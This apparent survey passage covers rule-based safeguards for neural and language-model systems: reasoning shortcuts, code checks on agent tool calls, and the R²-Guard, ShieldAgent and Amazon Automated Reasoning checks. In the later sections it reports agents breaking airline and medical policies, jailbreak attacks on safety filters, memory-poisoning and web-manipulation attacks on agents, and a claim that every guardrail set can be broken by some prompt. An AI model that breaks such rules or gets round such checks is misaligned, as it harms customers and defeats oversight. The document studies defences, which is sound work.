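For BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix all 21 meanings, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. However, the researchers represented each driving dataset with only eight handmade scenes. The complete data might rule out many of the shortcuts, so the counts are upper limits for the real task. If the solver finds no shortcut with a few scenes, adding scenes cannot create one.

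In the digit tasks, the check also assumes that the network reads a digit the same way regardless of what is next to it. Ordinary addition with all 100 pairs would pass the check, yet nearly all the networks that read both digits together learned shortcuts. A team that relies on the check therefore has to build the network so that the assumption holds.

### Uncertain concepts

When the rules and labels allow several meanings, a network could report uncertainty instead of settling on one. Suppose a picture shows only a pedestrian, and the labels leave three possibilities: red light, pedestrian or both. If the network assigns each a probability of one third, the probability of a pedestrian is two thirds. An ambulance that stops when this probability is above 0.5 would stop, even though the network has not learned what a pedestrian is.

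Many systems cannot represent this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent. They would have to give `red_light` and `pedestrian` a probability of two thirds each. The probability that neither is present would then be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so `stop` would get only 0.89. The label is "stop", so training pushes that probability toward 1, which it can reach only if the network assigns probability 1 to at least one concept, possibly the wrong one.

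Takemura, Inoue and Nishino cite a 2025 result by van Krieken, Minervini, Ponti and Vergari that the independence assumption prevents models from representing uncertainty about combinations of concepts. They also describe BEARS, a 2024 method that uses Bayesian estimation to make a model aware of its shortcuts. Developers can use such a method to find which concepts need labels, but it cannot determine the intended meaning without additional information.

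### Which guarantees survive

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections remain mathematically true when a network reports pedestrians as red lights. They no longer support the conclusions that people want to draw from them:

| Guarantee | What remains true | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a printed logic program | `stop` follows from `pedestrian` | the vehicle stops because of a pedestrian |
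| Sound rule of a graph network | the network predicts the head whenever the given facts satisfy the body | the given facts are true |
| Shield | the agent never drives while the input includes `pedestrian` | the agent never drives at a pedestrian |
| Probabilistic shield | the filtered policy is at least as safe by the program's own calculation | the filtered policy is at least as safe on the road |
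| Output layer | every output satisfies the rules | the output describes the picture |
| Certified decision for one picture | small changes to the picture do not alter the decision | the same concepts will work with new rules |

A certificate that covers the path from picture to decision is the least vulnerable to shortcuts. If a verifier has shown that the car stops for a certain picture of a pedestrian and every slightly altered version, that result holds even if the network relies on a shortcut. But the certificate applies only to the rules in the test, and with the ambulance's rules, the verifier could certify just as rigorously that the vehicle drives on.

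One of the main attractions of these systems is that engineers can edit the rules without retraining the network, but this also makes the shortcut dangerous in the ambulance. The shortcut makes explanations misleading too. The car would report that it stopped for a red light, and an engineer investigating a complaint would look for a fault in the wrong place.

Some systems in the earlier sections do not have this weakness. NUDGE got its objects directly from the game software, and the ROAD-R detectors learned from labels for the concepts themselves. Those detectors can still make ordinary detection errors, but their training labels fix the meaning of `pedestrian`.

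When a network has learned its concepts from decisions, developers can test those concepts directly on pictures with concept labels, which takes far fewer labels than training. If the network correctly reports a pedestrian in all 300 randomly chosen pictures that contain one, its miss rate under the same conditions is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In the car example, the first picture of a pedestrian would have revealed the shortcut.

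## Rule-based safeguards for language-model agents

Reasoning shortcuts arise when a network has to learn what its symbols mean. A language model used by an airline can often avoid this problem, because the booking database already records who owns a ticket and whether the flight has left, and ordinary code can read both facts.

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, which are functions that look up a booking, cancel a ticket or send a message. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result. Companies usually put their rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The model follows these rules most of the time, but a check in the surrounding program can refuse a forbidden call whatever the model writes, much as a shield does for a game-playing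 agent.

### Which requirements code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) first looked for written requirements in 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents, to find out how far such checks reach. In 49 benchmarks the agent receives no safety policy, and in another 19 it receives only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. Seven benchmarks have requirements precise enough to check, and in two of those the requirements apply only to single tasks.

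From the remaining five, the researchers chose τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings, and CAR-bench, in which it acts as a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which is about medical records and had no safety policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements for it, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38. The researchers then removed sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil, and judged by hand whether code could enforce the rest:

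| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Enforceable ones that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench (car assistant) | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

API validation, which checks the arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, is one of six mechanisms they considered:

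| Mechanism | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer |
| Schema constraint | reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | a fixed dialogue, not the model, asks the customer to confirm |
| Response template | show a fixed summary after a cancellation |
| Temporal logic | block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
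| Information flow | keep data about other passengers away from the agent |

Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements need temporal logic or information-flow control, the two mechanisms that take the most work to build. Recent research has focused on these two, and Hong and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked the mechanisms that are easier to build.

Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or anything that takes common sense. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back", and the agent could still promise compensation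 in a message.

The 74 per cent figure comes from only three policies, one of them written largely by a language model. It also gives every requirement equal weight, so it does not measure how much of the possible harm the checks prevent.

### From a policy sentence to a check

According to the airline's policy, the agent cannot help with a cancellation if the customer has already flown any part of the trip. Another requirement is that customers may cancel only their own tickets. In simplified code, the two become:

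```
cancel_ticket(user_id, ticket_id):
    ticket = entry for ticket_id in the booking database
    if user_id is not ticket.user:       refuse: "not this customer's ticket"
    if any flight on ticket was flown:   refuse: "trip already begun"
    otherwise:                           cancel the ticket
```

The programmer has to define terms that the policy leaves open, such as "flown". A rule that only checks whether the departure time has passed would prevent a customer whose flight never took off from cancelling. Checking a status field that the airline sets after departure would be safer.

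A check can also fail when the model supplies one of the values being compared. The original tool takes only `ticket_id`. Hong and colleagues added `user_id` so that the code could compare it with the ticket owner's ID, but the model fills in this argument. If a customer gives a stranger's ticket number, and the model looks up the ticket and copies the owner's ID into the call, the check passes and the stranger loses the flight. A developer can prevent this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

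### The effect on violations and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. The full policy was in the system prompt both times, and another language model played the customer. The table shows how often the agents broke an enforceable requirement without the checks, and how many tasks they completed:

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks |
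|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, user tries to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks, the violation rate is necessarily zero in every row, because the researchers used the same checks to count violations and to block them. In MedAgentBench, the zero covers only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. In CAR-bench, a separate score for following the whole policy, partly judged by a language model, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

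Agents succeeded more often with the checks in every comparison, although the gains on τ²-Bench are too small to rule out chance (with GPT-5, the difference is one task out of 50). Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because it comes with an error message. An agent that would have finished with a wrong cancellation instead sees which rule it broke and tries something else.

GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o, and newer models may break fewer still. But at a violation rate of 1 per cent, an airline with a million conversations a year would still have 10,000 in which the agent broke a rule, and the ownership check takes one line of code.

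### R²-Guard: rules between categories of harm

Tool checks do not help when the danger lies in the text itself, as in a request for instructions for self-harm. Companies screen such text with classifiers that estimate how likely it is to be unsafe. Many of these classifiers treat the categories of harm separately, although instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, connect the categories with rules:

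```
self_harm ← self_harm_instructions
unsafe    ← self_harm
```

Existing classifiers supply a probability p for each category and for `unsafe`, and each rule has a weight w. R²-Guard goes through every combination of true and false and computes:

```
score     = (product of p for true atoms and 1 − p for false ones)
            × exp(sum of w over the rules that hold)
P(unsafe) = (sum of scores where unsafe is true) / (sum of all scores)
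```

This resembles weighted model counting, except that a combination that breaks a rule loses weight instead of dropping out. Suppose the classifiers give `self_harm` 0.8 and `unsafe` 0.4, and the second rule has a weight of 2:

| `self_harm` | `unsafe` | Product | Rule holds? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.32 | yes | 2.36 |
| true | false | 0.48 | no | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.08 | yes | 0.59 |
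| false | false | 0.12 | yes | 0.89 |

The probability of `unsafe` rises from 0.40 to 2.95 / 4.32, or 0.68. But the rule can also lower the probability that the text concerns self-harm. If the classifier had given `unsafe` only 0.05, this would be the main effect, and even an infinite weight would raise `unsafe` only to 0.21. The correction layers in an earlier section had the same problem when they had to change one of two conflicting outputs.

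R²-Guard groups related categories and processes one group at a time in a circuit, so it does not need to go through every combination of all the categories. This takes 6 per cent of the time and detects unsafe text about equally well. Developers can set the weights without labelled text by generating random category scores and treating an example as unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. On the two datasets where Kang and Li compared the methods, this worked about as well as training on real examples.

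They tested R²-Guard on six datasets. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. They also used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are additions or rewordings meant to get a request past the filter:

| System | Average area, six datasets | AdvBench requests flagged | Flagged under jailbreak |
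|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 | 54.1% | 40.5% |
| Highest score from several classifiers | 0.816 | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| R²-Guard | 0.869 | 100% | 98.7% |

The row above R²-Guard is the fairest comparison, since it uses the same classifiers without the rules. The rules thus add about 0.05 to the area, roughly half of the lead over LlamaGuard. (The abstract's gains of 30.2 and 59.5 per cent over LlamaGuard are relative, and the first is for a single dataset.)

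The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged every text would score 100 per cent. R²-Guard may simply give higher probabilities to all texts, and Kang and Li do not report how many harmless texts it flags at the same threshold. Two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, which reword the whole request, reduced its detection rate further, though it still beat the other filters. Kang and Li attribute the drop partly to rewording that makes requests less harmful, such as changing a gun to a water gun.

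### ShieldAgent: from policy documents to rule circuits

People have to write R²-Guard's rules by hand. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act and translate them into temporal logic. GPT-4o then splits up vague rules and merges duplicates, and experts can correct the result. The system groups the rules by action, so an attempt to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion.

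Before the agent acts, ShieldAgent determines whether each condition in the relevant rules is true. It might search the conversation for the user's consent, ask a small language model a yes-or-no question, or send a picture to a moderation service. A program then checks the rules, and the final decision comes from a weighted calculation.

In ShieldAgent, the rule that an agent may delete data only if the user has confirmed it might have a weight of 2. Without confirmation, deleting breaks the rule and not deleting satisfies it. ShieldAgent would then give "delete" a probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12, and "do not delete" 0.88, a difference of −0.76. It allows the action only if the difference is at least a threshold that the user sets, so a threshold of −0.2 would block this deletion. But if training had given the rule a weight of only 0.2, the difference would be −0.10, and the agent could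 delete the data without confirmation.

Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false alarms. Weighting makes sense for rules that nobody has reviewed, but it turns a written prohibition into a soft constraint.

Their benchmark covers web agents on six kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and the software platform GitLab. They attacked an agent by planting misleading examples in its memory or by manipulating the web pages. These are averages over the two kinds of attack:

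| Guardrail | Accuracy | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is 8 percentage points more accurate than GuardAgent, an earlier system in which a language model writes the checking code. The 11.3 per cent gain reported in the abstract matches the relative improvement over checking one rule at a time. Splitting up a policy helps, since GPT-4o named fewer than a third of the broken rules when it had the whole document in its prompt.

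The attacks aimed to break rules that the researchers had already extracted, so the benchmark provides little evidence about rules that the extraction missed. In a live test, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed GitLab tasks that followed the policy from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half still broke it. The best result was 80.5 per cent, on a map site. Hong and colleagues classify ShieldAgent as a neural guardrail because language models select the rules and carry out the checks.

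### Automated Reasoning checks: Amazon's commercial service

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks to companies whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, loans or employee benefits. The service combines language models with a logic solver to compare each answer with the company's written policy.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service works. All of them but one, a researcher at the University of Toronto, have Amazon affiliations. First, a language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, and experts can inspect, test and correct the result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

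```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Suppose a rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her she is eligible. A checking service has several language models separately translate this exchange into premises (`isFullTime` is true, `tenureMonths` is 18) and a claim (`eligibleForParentalLeave` is true). By default, the service reports the exchange as ambiguous unless three models produce logically equivalent translations.

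An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, then compares the claim with the rules:

| Result | What the solver has proved |
|---|---|
| Valid | the claim follows from the rules and premises |
| Invalid | the opposite of the claim follows |
| Satisfiable | the claim can be true or false |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules |

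For the employee with 18 months of service, the solver looks for a case where the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. It finds none, so the claim is valid. For an employee with 6 months, neither "eligible" nor "not eligible" is valid, because the rule does not cover shorter service. If the company meant "only after 12 months", the policy needs a second rule.

The solver is most useful when rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. With the 40 per cent senior discount, a processing fee and tax, the ticket costs $35.75, so a chatbot says the senior does not have enough money. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits limits the discount to 25 per cent but lowers the total to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two versions of Claude accepted the chatbot's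 wrong answer.

### What "99 per cent" measures

AWS advertises the service with "up to 99% verification accuracy". An and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99 per cent, which they define as 1 minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. Both are the company's own figures. In the paper's main test, the service made 1,689 decisions on answers about written policies, of which 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 faulty ones:

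| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 30 | 32.4% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier research system | 1 | 6.6% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0% | – | 100% |

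The last row, which follows from the definition of this measure, shows a weakness that An and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a system can raise its score by withholding approval. Amazon's service scored 42.4 per cent on accuracy in the usual sense, the share of correct verdicts, because it failed to approve most correct answers.

The solver made a third as many wrong approvals as the three judges, but it also approved fewer than half as many answers. It was wrong in 5.6 per cent of its approvals, compared with 7.6 per cent for the judges, so its proofs gave only a small advantage on this test.

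The service was tested on translated policies that nobody had corrected, which counts in its favour. After people spent several hours revising an airline's refund policy, wrong approvals in a small test fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. About a third of the test cases were new; the rest had been available during the revision. An and colleagues argue that a company can accept low approval rates because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. In another test on company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9 to 46 per cent.

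### The translation is still a prediction

According to AWS's documentation, the solver is mathematically sound, but the translation step uses language models and may contain errors. If an employee writes "I've been here for 2 years" and the description of `tenureMonths` is vague, a model may enter 2 instead of 24. The solver then applies the rules correctly to the wrong number. The drop from 27 to 10 wrong approvals suggests that requiring three models to agree removes many errors, but all three can make the same mistake.

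The checks can also miss parts of a text that the policy has no variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid, although it will probably list "fake" among the parts it could not translate. The checks do not detect malicious instructions hidden in the input either. They only report their findings, so the company's own software has to block the answer.

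*Position* (2026), which calls for symbolic checkers in neural systems, defends this division of labour on the grounds that a sound solver still makes the final decision when the translator is learned, whereas a learned judge makes the decision itself probabilistic. This is right about the solver, but customers need to know whether the answer they read is true, and that also requires a correct translation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on formally verified checks for tool calls, cites research on mistranslations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Comparing verdicts cannot reveal these errors, and the proposed remedy is another learned model.

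Some developers use the translated rules without a final check. *VERAFI* (2025) puts them in a financial agent's prompt as guidance, so compliance again depends on the model. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, told IT Brew that customers could one day let a chatbot book their travel and receive a proof they could check independently (Nihill, *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*). He also said the method helps less in ambiguous cases. For the booking, a check like the one in `cancel_ticket` avoids most of the difficulty because it reads the database instead of translating the conversation.

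### General-purpose agents

Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules for the agent as a whole. An airline agent has a few tools with known effects, but an agent that can run any command on a computer can delete a file in many ways. Narrower tools may help even without checks. The MedAgentBench agent broke a rule in 39 per cent of tasks when it wrote its own web requests, and in 23 per cent when it had eight specific tools instead. With those tools it completed slightly fewer tasks, 59 per cent instead of 64.

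In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious plan called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the outputs meet the specification in that model. The shield for the hot-water tank had all three on a small scale. The case for the plan is that testing can never cover every situation, and that this matters more as systems become more capable. Like a shield, the verifier could work with any network.

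Critics of formal verification for AI safety object that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers can describe how water flows into a tank, but nobody has a comparable model of how a persuasive message changes its reader's mind, or a formal definition of harm. Supporters can reply, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for shields, that a rough but cautious model is enough. The disagreement is largely about whether such a model would still permit useful work in an open setting, since one that allowed for every possible consequence of an email would rule out sending almost any.

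Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes an AI system disregard them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The difficulty he describes comes from the richness of human language, which a check on a database entry does not have to interpret. A prompt may lead the airline's agent to try to cancel a stranger's ticket, but it cannot change the owner's name in the database, so the ownership check would block the call. The check would not stop a prompt that leads the agent to cancel the customer's own ticket against the customer's wishes.
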